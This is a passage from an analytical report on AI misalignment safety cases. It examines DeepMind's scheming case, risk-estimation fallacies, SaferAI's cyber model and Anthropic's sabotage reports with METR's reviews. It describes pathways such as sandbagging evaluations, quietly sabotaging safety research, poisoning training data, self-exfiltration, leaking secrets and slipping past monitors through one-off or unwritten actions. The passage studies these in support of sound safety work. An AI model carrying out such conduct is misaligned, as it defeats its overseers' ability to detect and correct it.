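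Knight Capital isn't strictly a counter-example to a claim about severe harm, because it doesn't meet the reviewers' threshold. The firm lost about $460 million, less than half of the required $1 billion, and nobody died. But the case does show how quickly a bad change can do damage. The firm lost roughly $10 million a minute for 45 minutes, and at that rate it would have lost $1 billion in about an hour and 40 minutes.

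A better test would be an insider who caused severe harm on purpose without exceptional skill. The reviewers mention one candidate only in passing, the French bank Société Générale. In 2008 it lost about €4.9 billion on positions that a trader, Jérôme Kerviel, had hidden from the bank's controls with fictitious trades. The case bears directly on DeepMind's premise because the concealment was deliberate and oversight failed to stop it. The reviewers say it didn't involve "top-human covert behaviour", but that is hard to judge because nobody has defined top human-level stealth.

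The reviewers understood that DeepMind had deliberately worded its top claim broadly, on the assumption that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was misaligned or scheming. This is a reason to take the accidents more seriously, because if oversight is supposed to stop every kind of harmful change, an accident is a valid test of it.

### Grading the evidence

The reviewers also asked how strongly the test results supported each claim. For a claim C and a piece of evidence E, they considered how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false:

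$$\frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \text{not } C)}$$

Suppose a model without stealth fails the tests 95% of the time, while a stealthy one fails 20% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 4.75, and someone who was 50% confident that the model lacks stealth should become about 83% confident after it fails. But a stealthy model might fail 60% of the time, because it was underperforming on purpose or needed tools that the tests didn't provide. The ratio then falls to about 1.6, and confidence rises only to 61%.

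Those figures are invented, and the reviewers published none of their own because they considered the inputs too subjective. They used five grades, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation:

| Claim | Grade |
|---|---|
| The stealth tests reflect the stealth that real scheming requires | Moderate |
| The model does worse than people on the stealth tests | Moderate |
| The model lacks top human-level stealth | Weak |
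| The model fails the situational awareness tests | Moderate |
| A model that fails those tests lacks basic situational awareness | Weak |
| The model lacks sufficient situational awareness | Weak |

There was therefore moderate evidence of how well Gemini 2.5 Pro would do on tasks like DeepMind's, and weak evidence of what it could do in deployment. The reviewers said the exercise forced them to examine the evidence carefully, but that the grades themselves weren't directly useful.

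The tests are meant to show that a model lacks stealth and situational awareness, but a model with both abilities might sandbag, or fail the tests on purpose. DeepMind listed this as a defeater and offered no way to rule it out. Testing a series of models would partly address the problem. If these abilities develop gradually, a model able to hide them should have weaker predecessors that passed some of the tests. Failures across the whole series wouldn't be conclusive, but they would be more convincing than a single model's failures.

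### Narrowing the claim

DeepMind deserves a fair amount of credit for publishing its premises, tests and known defeaters. The reviewers could not have found these problems otherwise, and they describe the safety case as unusually explicit for a public document of this kind.

The reviewers also held the safety case to the standard of a deployment decision, which may not have been its purpose. They identified 14 possible purposes, from informing a release decision to discouraging regulation. Google cited the safety case in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which suggests that it was more than an academic exercise. But Google DeepMind later called its misalignment thresholds exploratory and illustrative, and attached no explicit criteria for accepting risk to them. If DeepMind meant the safety case as a research sketch, it is hard to fault the company for omitting a full record of hazards.

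The top claim was too broad because it covered severe harm from a misaligned model by any route, while the argument supporting it addressed only scheming. The reviewers recommend that DeepMind either state the mechanism and setting in the claim or add arguments about the other pathways. A narrower version might read: "Over the next four months, with the access and oversight described here, Gemini 2.5 Pro is very unlikely to cause a loss above $1 billion by scheming inside Google DeepMind." Test results could support or undermine that claim, and it would exclude honest mistakes like CrowdStrike's. Anthropic (2025) likewise limited its pilot report to sabotage through a model's own actions.

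Narrowing the claim makes it easier to defend, but the other pathways to harm then have to be covered elsewhere, and it isn't clear that anyone has done this in DeepMind's case. The company's safety research discusses both mistakes and the risks that arise when many AI systems interact, but the reviewers found neither in its Frontier Safety Framework. The framework also doesn't cover combinations, such as a person misusing a model that is also scheming.

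A narrow claim also holds only for a limited time. DeepMind expected its argument to hold for "immediate successors" within four months, but it named no test result that would invalidate the argument sooner. Developers are trying to improve many of the underlying abilities because an agent that understands its situation and plans creatively is more useful. By the time of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google had reported gains on its misalignment tests but still considered the model too inconsistent, as thezvi noted in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*.

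Google DeepMind's framework now has a tracked capability level for stealth and situational awareness. The company's October 2026 safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon*, includes a broader assessment of loss-of-control risks, with a section on its key assumptions, and a separate assessment of the model's alignment. The company seems to be moving away from relying on inability alone, which makes sense for a model much more capable than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

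## Estimating risk from a list of pathways

The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case rated their pathways in words. To compare its risk with a limit such as 1 in 10,000, a developer has to give each pathway a probability, add the probabilities together and allow for pathways it hasn't thought of. People make predictable errors at each stage, some of which make the estimate too high and others too low.

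### Multiplying the steps

At the update company, a $1 billion loss through sabotage takes five steps: the agent acquires an unintended aim, it hides harmful code, review misses the code, the update spreads widely, and customers recover slowly. Call these steps S₁ to S₅. The chance that all of them happen is

$$P(S_1)\,P(S_2 \mid S_1)\,P(S_3 \mid S_1,S_2)\cdots P(S_5 \mid S_1,\dots,S_4)$$

Each factor after the first is the chance of a step given that every earlier step has happened. Suppose the company forgets this and asks five specialists for the chance of one step each, and each answers 0.3. If the steps are independent, the chance of the whole sequence is 0.3⁵, or about 0.002. But if each later step is 90% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the chance is 0.3 × 0.9⁴, or about 0.2, which is 81 times as high. The specialists could be right in both cases, because a step can be 30%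 likely overall and 90% likely once the earlier ones have happened. From their answers alone, the company can conclude only that the chance of all five steps is between 0 and 30%.

Steps in an AI pathway often share a cause. A company racing a competitor may review code hastily, skip the trial release to a small group of customers and neglect its undo tool. An agent able to fool reviewers can probably also pick a fault that is hard to undo. Shared causes make the pathway's true probability higher than the product of separate estimates for each step. Sometimes one step instead makes another less likely (very destructive code may be easier to spot), but this seems less common in pathways where one capable system carries out several of the steps.

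A paediatrician made the same mistake in the murder trial of Sally Clark, an English solicitor accused of killing her two babies. As Fallacy Files' *The Independence Fallacy* recounts, the paediatrician took the rate of unexplained infant death in families like Clark's, about 1 in 8,500, and multiplied it by itself to get 1 in 73 million as the chance of two such deaths. That calculation treats the deaths as unrelated, although the babies had the same parents and home. The jury convicted Clark in 1999, and a court overturned the conviction in 2003.

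### Detail and the conjunction fallacy

A pathway can never be more likely than the outcome it leads to, but people often judge that it is. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this error the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), which includes an experiment on professional forecasters.

In July 1982, 115 analysts at a forecasting conference in Istanbul answered questions about the likelihood of future events. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations in the same year. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion followed by the suspension. The analysts also gave the more detailed scenario a higher probability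 when asked about oil. They gave a 30% fall in American oil consumption a 0.22% chance, and the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices a 0.36% chance.

No analyst saw both versions of a question, so none had an obvious chance to notice the contradiction. But seeing both doesn't always help. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known problem, students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate, and 85% judged it more likely that she was a feminist bank teller than that she was a bank teller.

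An invasion of Poland provides a reason for the break in relations, which makes the break easier to imagine. A pathway likewise makes a harm easier to imagine. If the update company's board reads three pages on how an agent might sabotage an update, it may well give that story a higher probability than it would have given "a loss above $1 billion from any cause". An easy check is to ask a different group of people to estimate the probability of the outcome alone. If their estimate is lower than the board's estimate for sabotage, at least one of the two is wrong.

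### Long chains and the multiple-stage fallacy

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that dividing an event into stages often makes the estimate of its probability too low. His main example is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to survive, and a 50% chance of surviving each one gives about 1.6% overall.

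The problem is mostly with the estimates for the later stages. *Multiple stage fallacy* allows that a low forecast may have been reasonable in 2015, since the result surprised many people. But if Trump had already survived four stages, he would be a much stronger candidate than he was in August 2015, and estimating 50% for each of the last two stages would still give him only a 25% chance of passing both. When the race reached that point in late March 2016, prediction markets put his chance at about 75%. *Multiple stage fallacy* suggests that this might break down into an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of then getting through the convention.

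Multiplying the probabilities of stages can give too low an estimate for three reasons. People may not update on the earlier stages when they estimate the later ones. They also prefer middling probabilities, as *The multiple stage fallacy* describes. Ten stages at 80% each give 11%, so anyone who wants an event to look unlikely can add stages. Finally, the event might happen even if one of the stages doesn't. Warnings about overconfidence can make the problem worse, because a correct estimate of 90% for a late stage sounds reckless to someone who has just read them. Similarly, a reader who knows from the conjunction fallacy that detailed stories are less likely than they sound may accept too small a product without checking the factors.

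Yudkowsky recommends never reasoning this way. He cited a post by the blogger jefftk, which breaks down the chance that cryonics will work, as an "egregious" example. In his reply, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, jefftk accepts that people can misuse the method. A complete ban would be hard to follow in a safety case, because some harms need several things to go wrong, and a single overall guess would hide that.

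Adding up pathways can cause the opposite error from multiplying steps. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that when an event can happen in many ways, slightly overestimating the probability of each produces a large overestimate for the event. Suppose an analyst is unwilling to assign any pathway a probability below 1%. Twenty independent pathways would then give an estimated 18% chance of harm, and a hundred would give 63%, even if the true risk of each is one in a million. A developer that multiplies many steps within each pathway and then adds up many pathways is exposed to both errors, which are unlikely to cancel out.

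### Carlsmith's estimate

The best-known step-by-step estimate of risk from AI comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, by 2070. The pathway has six premises, and each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true:

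| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans, understand how power works, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build such systems so that they won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
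| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%, an estimate Carlsmith called "highly-unstable". Raising each of the first five figures by ten percentage points gives 12%, and lowering each by ten gives 1.8%. The higher result is more than six times the lower, yet few people could defend choosing 40% over 50%, or the reverse, for the third premise. In May 2022 Carlsmith revised the overall estimate to above 10%.

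Carlsmith anticipated the charge of a multiple-stage fallacy. He warned that people find it hard to imagine fully accepting the earlier premises, and that reluctance to give any premise a very high probability will lower the product as premises are added. As a partial check, he restated the argument with fewer premises, and also in a positive form (the chance that things go well), and tried to keep the probabilities consistent across the versions. He also replied, fairly, that a bias in one method doesn't show that another is better, since someone who estimates the conclusion directly may forget how many things it requires.

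Reviewers of the report who applied the same approach reached very different estimates, which Carlsmith later published with their reviews. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute put the probability above 77%, and the philosopher David Thorstad put it at 0.00002%, a difference of a factor of almost four million. Dividing the question into steps therefore doesn't guarantee that people will agree, but it does let them see which steps they disagree about, and researchers can then look for evidence on those. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), for example, matches its claims to Carlsmith's premises.

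Carlsmith also describes estimates from these premises as lower bounds, because a catastrophe of the same kind could happen even if some of the premises were false. Someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or a system less sophisticated than the first premise describes might seek power. The estimates also leave out every catastrophe that doesn't involve AI systems seeking power.

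### Pathways nobody listed

A safety case has the same gap wherever its list of pathways is incomplete, and people are bad at judging how large the gap is. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested this in *Fault Trees* (1978). They showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start, with six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems", and asked how often each branch would be to blame. Other people saw the same diagram with three of the named branches removed. Those people should have moved the missing causes into "all other problems", but they moved only a small part of them:

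| Branches removed | Share given to "all other problems" | Share it should have had |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | |
| Starting system, ignition, vandalism | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Battery, fuel system, other engine faults | 22.7% | 61.1% |

The last column adds the original 7.8% to the shares that people with the full diagram gave to the missing branches. Expertise helped only a little. Car mechanics with an average of 15 years' experience gave "all other problems" about 22% when it should have had 44%. They knew that cars have ignition systems, but they didn't consider them enough when the diagram left ignition out.

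Tversky and Derek Koehler offered an explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). In their account, people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. A description A gathers a certain amount of support, s(A), from whatever evidence it brings to mind, and the judged probability of A as against an alternative B is

$$P(A, B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A) + s(B)}$$

If someone "unpacks" A into separate parts A₁ and A₂, the parts usually bring more evidence to mind than the single description did, so

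$$s(A) \le s(A_1) + s(A_2)$$

In one study, students judged that 58% of deaths in the United States have natural causes. When asked about the parts separately, they gave 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to other natural causes, which add up to 73%. "All other problems" doesn't name any of the problems it covers, so the theory predicts that people will give it too little weight.

A longer list of pathways raises the estimated total even when nobody has learned anything new about the system. The higher estimate may be more accurate, because the shorter list made people forget some risks, or less accurate, because the longer list makes them overestimate small ones. The experiment with cars suggests that forgetting is a serious problem, but it can't show which error is larger for AI.

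For these reasons, a sum over the listed pathways is only a partial estimate of the risk. Let L be the event that the harm arrives by at least one listed pathway. Then

$$P(L) \le \sum_{i=1}^{n} P(H_i) \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(L) \le P(H)$$

The sum of the pathway probabilities is an upper bound on P(L), the risk from the listed pathways. The true risk of the harm is also at least P(L), so the sum could be higher or lower than the true risk. The sum becomes an upper bound on the true risk only if the developer adds enough to cover unlisted pathways.

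The amount added for unlisted pathways can decide whether a system passes. The update company's bounds for its three listed pathways came to 0.75 in 10,000, against a limit of 1 in 10,000. If unlisted pathways make up 14% of the total risk, as the people with the first pruned diagram supposed, the total is 0.87 in 10,000 and the agent passes. If they make up 47%, the total is 1.41 in 10,000 and it fails. These percentages come from a study of cars and shouldn't be used as estimates for AI, but an error of this size is plausible.

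### A quantitative model of cyber misuse

The most detailed attempt so far to put numbers on AI pathways comes from SaferAI, a research group that works on AI risk management. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, explain the method, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply it to nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by leading states. For each kind, they estimate

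$$\text{yearly loss} = \text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times P(\text{success}) \times \text{damage per success}$$

They start from a world in which attackers get no real help from AI. In one scenario, ransomware gangs of about ten people break into small and medium-sized businesses through a flaw in a public web application, steal data and then encrypt it. The team took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' tactics. The range in the table is meant to contain the true value with 90% probability.

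| Step | Best estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Get in through the web application | 60% | 25–90% |
| Run malicious code | 50% | 20–90% |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% | 25–90% |
| Map the network | 85% | 70–95% |
| Spread to other machines | 65% | 50–80% |
| Collect the data | 90% | 75–95% |
| Keep control from outside | 90% | 80–100% |
| Send the data out | 85% | 70–90% |
| Encrypt the files | 80% | 60–90% |

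Multiplying the best estimates gives a success rate of 6.4%. With 10 gangs, 200 attempts per gang each year and $0.8 million of damage per success, the expected loss is about $102 million a year. Multiplying the bottoms of the nine ranges gives a success rate of 0.1%, and multiplying the tops gives 43%. If the errors were unrelated, the true rate would be unlikely to lie near either extreme. But a shared cause, such as small businesses having much better defences than the team supposed, would make many of the estimates wrong in the same direction.

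To model the effect of AI, the team linked most of the quantities to one of two benchmarks: Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag puzzles, or BountyBench, which uses flaws from real software. They ranked the tasks in each benchmark by difficulty and picked five. For each task, they asked cybersecurity experts to imagine attackers with full use of an AI model that could reliably solve that task but nothing harder, and to estimate a given quantity in that case. Each expert gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. The experts then discussed their reasons and estimated again. A simulation drew values from these ranges many times to produce a distribution for the yearly loss.

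This takes a lot of expert time. The ransomware scenario alone required 50 estimates per person. Nine of the 43 experts the team approached agreed to take part, so the human experts covered only that scenario. For the other scenarios, the team prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds, and had one human expert check for implausible answers.

On the scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower, and the estimated increase in total risk differed by more than a factor of ten in some cases. The ranges were also wide. With AI as capable as the best models of late 2025, the simulated experts' most likely figure for the number of gangs was 12, with a range of about 4 to 58, and their range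 for the chance of getting malicious code to run was 10% to 92%.

Some results probably reflect the estimation method more than the actual risk. In two of the nine scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI at the late-2025 level appeared to reduce the risk. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, which is possible. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates had, which removed the rare large values that had kept the average high. The human experts made errors too. One estimated a quantity at a third of its value without AI, apparently having overlooked the original figure.

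The link to benchmarks is weak for some steps. No available benchmark measured ransom negotiation, so the team used Cybench because its cryptography puzzles give some indication of how well an attacker can encrypt files. A benchmark also stops being informative once a model solves every task, since a stronger model can't score any higher.

The team could check the ransomware model against real records, an advantage over models of rare catastrophes. The model's figures imply that each gang member takes in about $210,000 of ransom before costs. For the roughly 3,000 people the team thinks are in the business, that comes to about $600 million, compared with $813 million in payments recorded worldwide in 2024. Murray and colleagues also sent one expert reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had deliberately falsified, and the reviewer objected to all three. These checks are encouraging,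 but they concern the estimates without AI, and there is little data yet to check the estimates of what AI adds.

### What the model leaves out

Models of this kind normally include a "leak" term for unmodelled causes, which would correspond to P(H_unlisted) in a safety case. Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity and acknowledge that they haven't included every path to success. They also don't estimate total cyber risk, because experts could credibly estimate only quite specific scenarios, and nine of those leave out most of the field. The scenarios also exclude entirely new kinds of attack.

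The risk model also leaves out some dependencies between quantities. If AI makes attacks more likely to succeed, more criminals will presumably try them, but the model doesn't link the number of attackers to the chance of success. A larger problem would arise if an AI model underperformed on the benchmarks, either deliberately or because testers didn't try hard enough. The risk estimates for every scenario would then be too low, and Murray and colleagues expect this uncertainty to outweigh any other in the risk model.

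The model also estimates a different quantity from the one in a safety case's outcome claim. Its result is an expected loss of $102 million a year, from about 128 successful attacks at $0.8 million each, and almost nothing can be inferred from this about the chance of one attack that costs $1 billion. The experts gave ranges for the average damage, so a rare disaster affects the result only if they allowed for it. Murray and colleagues accept that this probably makes their estimates too low, and that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance of a loss above some amount. To support the update company's claim, a model would have to estimate that chance directly.

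### False precision and vague words

A figure like $102 million looks much more certain than the guesses behind it, and a reader who sees it in a summary may never look at the ranges. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. A developer who wanted a low estimate could also get one by slightly lowering the value for each of the nine steps. In the ransomware scenario, lowering every value by a tenth cuts the product from 6.4% to 2.5%.

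Describing the risk as "low" looks less precise than giving a number, but it is still a guess, and people who agree on the word may mean different probabilities by it. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's forecasting office, gave an example in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951, an intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

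Carlsmith prefers rough numbers to phrases like "significant risk" because numbers make it easier to disagree productively. Murray and colleagues add that numbers can turn out to be wrong. If a model predicts that AI will multiply the damage from an attack by ten and the damage stays flat, someone has to explain why, whereas a prediction of a "significant" increase is compatible with almost any result. Most regulators seem to prefer numbers too, as Koessler and colleagues found that purely verbal risk thresholds appear to be very uncommon in regulation.

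Chin doesn't put numbers on pathways, which is sensible for those with feedback loops, since a fixed chain of steps describes them poorly. For risks that do follow a chain, a developer can estimate probability in bands that each span a factor of ten, as *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) proposed. Bands show the uncertainty better than a point estimate does, and they still distinguish a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 100,000.

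On balance, numbers with published ranges are better than words, because other people can find the weak guesses and replace them. They are more useful for estimating how much a change would reduce risk than for showing that total risk is below a threshold. For example, the update company might find that halving the rate at which reviewers miss bad code would halve the risk from all three of its listed pathways. That finding would hold even if its estimate of total risk were ten times too low, but its claim that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 would not.

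## Pathway lists in developers' risk reports

Anthropic describes the risk from misalignment in words such as "very low" and supports this with a list of pathways. It published a pilot report in October 2025 and further reports in February, April and August 2026 on how its models might contribute to a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and examines developers' safety claims, reviewed several of these reports. By the end of 2026, the lists could also be compared with real incidents.

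### The pilot report

Anthropic's pilot report (2025) mainly concerns Claude Opus 4 and covers only sabotage by the model itself. It excludes harm in which human malice is central, as well as lesser faults such as flattering users or writing code just to pass tests.

Anthropic described nine pathways. It rated how often the model would have to misbehave (frequency) and how difficult the hardest single action would be (complexity). It then rated how much reassurance it took from mitigating factors such as the model's apparent lack of motive and the company's monitoring.

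| Pathway | Frequency | Complexity | Reassurance from lack of motive | Reassurance from monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quietly doing poor work across safety research | High | Low | Strong | Weak |
| Sabotaging a few important safety experiments or systems | Low | High | Moderate | Moderate |
| Planting flaws in code for future misaligned models to use | Low | High | Moderate | Moderate |
| Poisoning the training data of future models | Moderate | Moderate | Strong | Moderate |
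| Leaking secrets to damage the developer | Low | Low | Moderate | Weak |
| Copying itself to an outside server and running there | Low | High | Moderate | Strong |
| Running unmonitored inside the company for a long period | Moderate | High | Moderate | Weak |
| Sabotaging research at other AI developers | Varied | Varied | Moderate | Moderate |
| Manipulating decisions in major governments | High | Moderate | Strong | Moderate |

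Each of these pathways ends in an intermediate outcome, such as corrupted safety research, that would make a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic expected the overwhelming majority of the risk to pass through one of these outcomes, or through a similar one that the same mitigating factors would address. Meta similarly treated losing its ability to monitor a model as an outcome. By stopping at intermediate outcomes, Anthropic avoided guessing how a catastrophe would unfold, but it also never estimated the steps from those outcomes to a catastrophe.

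### Long plans and one-off actions

Anthropic based much of its reassurance on three general claims about Opus 4. The model made clear errors on tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work. It couldn't reliably hide its reasoning or the evidence of its actions on complex tasks. And it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across interactions, although it might still take clearly misaligned actions in rare, isolated cases.

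In one of the tests behind these claims, Opus 4 had to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without getting caught. When it reasoned in writing first, it couldn't avoid mentioning the side task. Anthropic wasn't confident that its testers had drawn out the model's full ability, but thought the performance was poor enough to support the claim about hiding.

This is strong evidence against any pathway that requires a long plan or frequent misbehaviour. Suppose monitoring has a chance d of catching each misaligned action, independently of the others. The chance that n actions all go unnoticed is then

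$$(1-d)^n$$

If d is only 5%, a model that needs 100 such actions has a 0.6% chance of going undetected. A handful of clear detections would be enough for Anthropic to withdraw the model, retrain it or monitor it much more closely. Complexity also makes undetected success less likely. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time has a 12% chance of completing 20 steps without an error, and many of its errors would be visible.

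Neither argument helps much against a single simple action. With n = 1, the model has a 95% chance of going unnoticed, and it doesn't need to be reliable over a long task. Leaks are the clearest example, since a model that can read confidential files needs little skill to post them online. Anthropic built 11 scenarios in which Opus 4 found evidence of severe wrongdoing at a fictional AI developer, ran each one ten times, and saw no leaks. By the rule of three, 110 runs without a leak are still consistent with a leak rate of up to about 2.7% in situations like these, which is high for an action that only has to happen once to cause harm. Anthropic accordingly called leaks the least well-mitigated pathway and the most likely to cause a significant incident, though it expected them to contribute much less to a catastrophe than the more direct pathways.

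Quietly doing poor work is a different kind of exception. It requires many actions, but each looks like an ordinary bug or a weak idea, so d may be close to zero and repetition does little to expose the model. Anthropic acknowledged that a model might do this without writing any reasoning about it, which would leave nothing for its monitors to detect. It relied on the lack of motive and on human involvement in the research, which it thought would keep selective poor work from more than tripling the time needed to run an experiment.

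Anthropic gave no probability for sabotage because it didn't think the pathways were understood well enough for its staff to agree on an estimate. It also couldn't confidently rank the pathways by expected harm. Leaving out a probability seems reasonable because many of the ratings depend on the same evidence. If the claim about dangerous goals were wrong, most of the pathways would become more likely at once, so multiplying and adding separate estimates could be badly misleading.

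Unlike DeepMind's scheming case, the pilot also listed circumstances that would cast doubt on its argument. These included a new model whose reasoning improved by as much as three months of early-2025 progress, or an important safety function that no human expert routinely checked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were already outside the pilot's scope when Anthropic published it. Bowman (2025) wrote in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the work took six months and used information from hundreds of people. A developer that releases a model every few months can't easily repeat that for each one.

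### The August 2026 report

By February 2026 the list had shrunk to eight pathways and no longer included leaks, according to METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. There is a reasonable case for removing leaks, because a leak contributes to a catastrophe only if damage to Anthropic makes the world less safe. But leaks were also the pathway Anthropic had been least able to rule out, so the shorter list looks better mitigated.

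Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August kept eight pathways and put them into a more formal argument. It covers models as of July 15, mainly Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model called Model 2. The threat model is an AI with powerful access inside an organisation that tampers with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that raises the risk of serious harm later. In simplified notation, Anthropic divides the expected catastrophic harm from misalignment, R, into three parts:

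$$R = R_{\text{listed}} + R_{\text{unlisted}} + R_{\text{engineered}}$$

The listed and unlisted terms cover misalignment that arises naturally in training, while the engineered term covers misalignment that a person or another AI model creates deliberately. Anthropic argues that the engineered risk is low because it is hard to build a dangerous hidden behaviour into a model undetected, and because few people who could do it would want to cause a catastrophe. The argument about motives is weaker, since one person with both the ability and the motive would be enough.

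Anthropic then divides the listed term by whether the misalignment is "pervasive", appearing across a wide range of situations, or "context-dependent", appearing only in particular ones. For each kind, the risk depends on how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would cause if nothing stopped it, and how likely the safeguards are to fail.

| Misalignment | Likelihood | Harm if nothing stops it | Chance that safeguards fail |
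|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because Anthropic has seen it | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low when combined with harm | Low when combined with likelihood | Low |

The table shows that Anthropic is only moderately confident it could contain a model with severe, pervasive misalignment. Its argument therefore relies heavily on the claim that no such model exists, and is most vulnerable if that claim is false.

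That claim depends on another, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. If a model can't hide misalignment and Anthropic hasn't seen severe misalignment, the model probably isn't severely misaligned. In the pilot, Anthropic could also cite Opus 4's unreliability on tasks longer than tens of minutes. That argument is now much weaker, because models worked for 10 to 34 hours per run in the cybersecurity incidents described below.

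Anthropic's case for its safeguards also has several steps. For most harms it could reverse, the company argues that a misaligned model would probably try more than once, that many of the attempts would happen where monitors operate, that the monitors would catch at least one, and that the company would then respond in time. Like the pilot's argument, this one relies on repeated attempts, so it is weaker for one-off actions. Anthropic treats irreversible harms and quiet underperformance separately, which is sensible because the chance to catch one of several attempts offers much less protection against either.

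### Is the list long enough?

The report addresses the unlisted term in a separate claim, headed "Threat modeling is sufficient". Anthropic argues that it thought carefully about how misalignment could lead to a catastrophe, that the eight pathways cover the possibilities it could identify, and that it has a good case that each pathway is unlikely or that safeguards would interrupt it. The discussion is about two pages long in a 186-page report.

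The argument that the list of pathways is complete rests on the company having thought of no others, and the experiments on car faults suggest that people are poor at noticing what a list leaves out. A careful search that finds no more pathways is still some evidence that few remain to be found, though how much depends on how the company searched.

Anthropic gave a better answer in its pilot report. It claimed that any pathway with severe risk, listed or not, would run into the same obstacles: the model's unreliability, its difficulty in hiding and its lack of dangerous goals. It called this a narrower claim and said it would not argue that its list was sufficient. Under this argument, evidence that the model can't carry out long, secret plans counts against any unlisted pathway that needs one. The argument gives much less protection against an unlisted pathway that needs only one simple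 action, or one in which the model has no secret to keep.

To test whether its list is nearly complete, the update company from the running example could ask two teams to list pathways to a $1 billion loss without talking to each other. If each team finds eight pathways, and six appear on both lists, ecologists' standard method for estimating animal populations gives a total of 8 × 8 / 6, or about 11, of which the teams have found ten. If only two appear on both lists, the estimate is 32, of which they have found 14. The method assumes that the teams search independently and that every pathway is equally easy to find. Neither assumption is quite true, and teams with the same blind spots will underestimate what they missed. But little overlap would be a clear warning that the list is incomplete, and a developer could publish the result.

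### METR's reviews

A list of pathways gives an outside reviewer specific claims to assess. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers graded the argument that risk was low for each of the nine pathways, then separately graded the claim that low risk on all nine implied low risk overall. They agreed with all of these claims and with the conclusion that sabotage risk was very low.

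METR's main objection was that Opus 4 could in theory be doing a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning, too simple to need writing down, which Anthropic's tests wouldn't reveal. Anthropic had shown that the model was bad at concealing complex plans, but a model might recognise a test or hide an unwanted goal without writing anything. METR considered this unlikely for Opus 4, partly because of experience with earlier models, and the objection only slightly lowered its confidence. The objection matters more for later models, which can do more without written reasoning.

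METR also disputed Anthropic's view that a model would gain little by pretending to be less capable. Anthropic had argued that an unreliable model gets less access and so fewer chances for sabotage. METR replied that a misaligned model might mislead researchers about trends while waiting for a better opportunity. The review process improved the pilot. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version lists 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had fixed some problems.

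The later reviews differed in how much METR could see and what it concluded:

- For the sabotage report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy. METR (2026) wrote two reviews, one of the February 11 version and one of a revised version it received on March 3.
- In METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the reviewers found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February conclusion that the risk from AI automating research was very low.
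- Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the August argument about pathways. They describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and METR didn't change its conclusions.
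- In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers had much more access. They agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed their early warning threshold.

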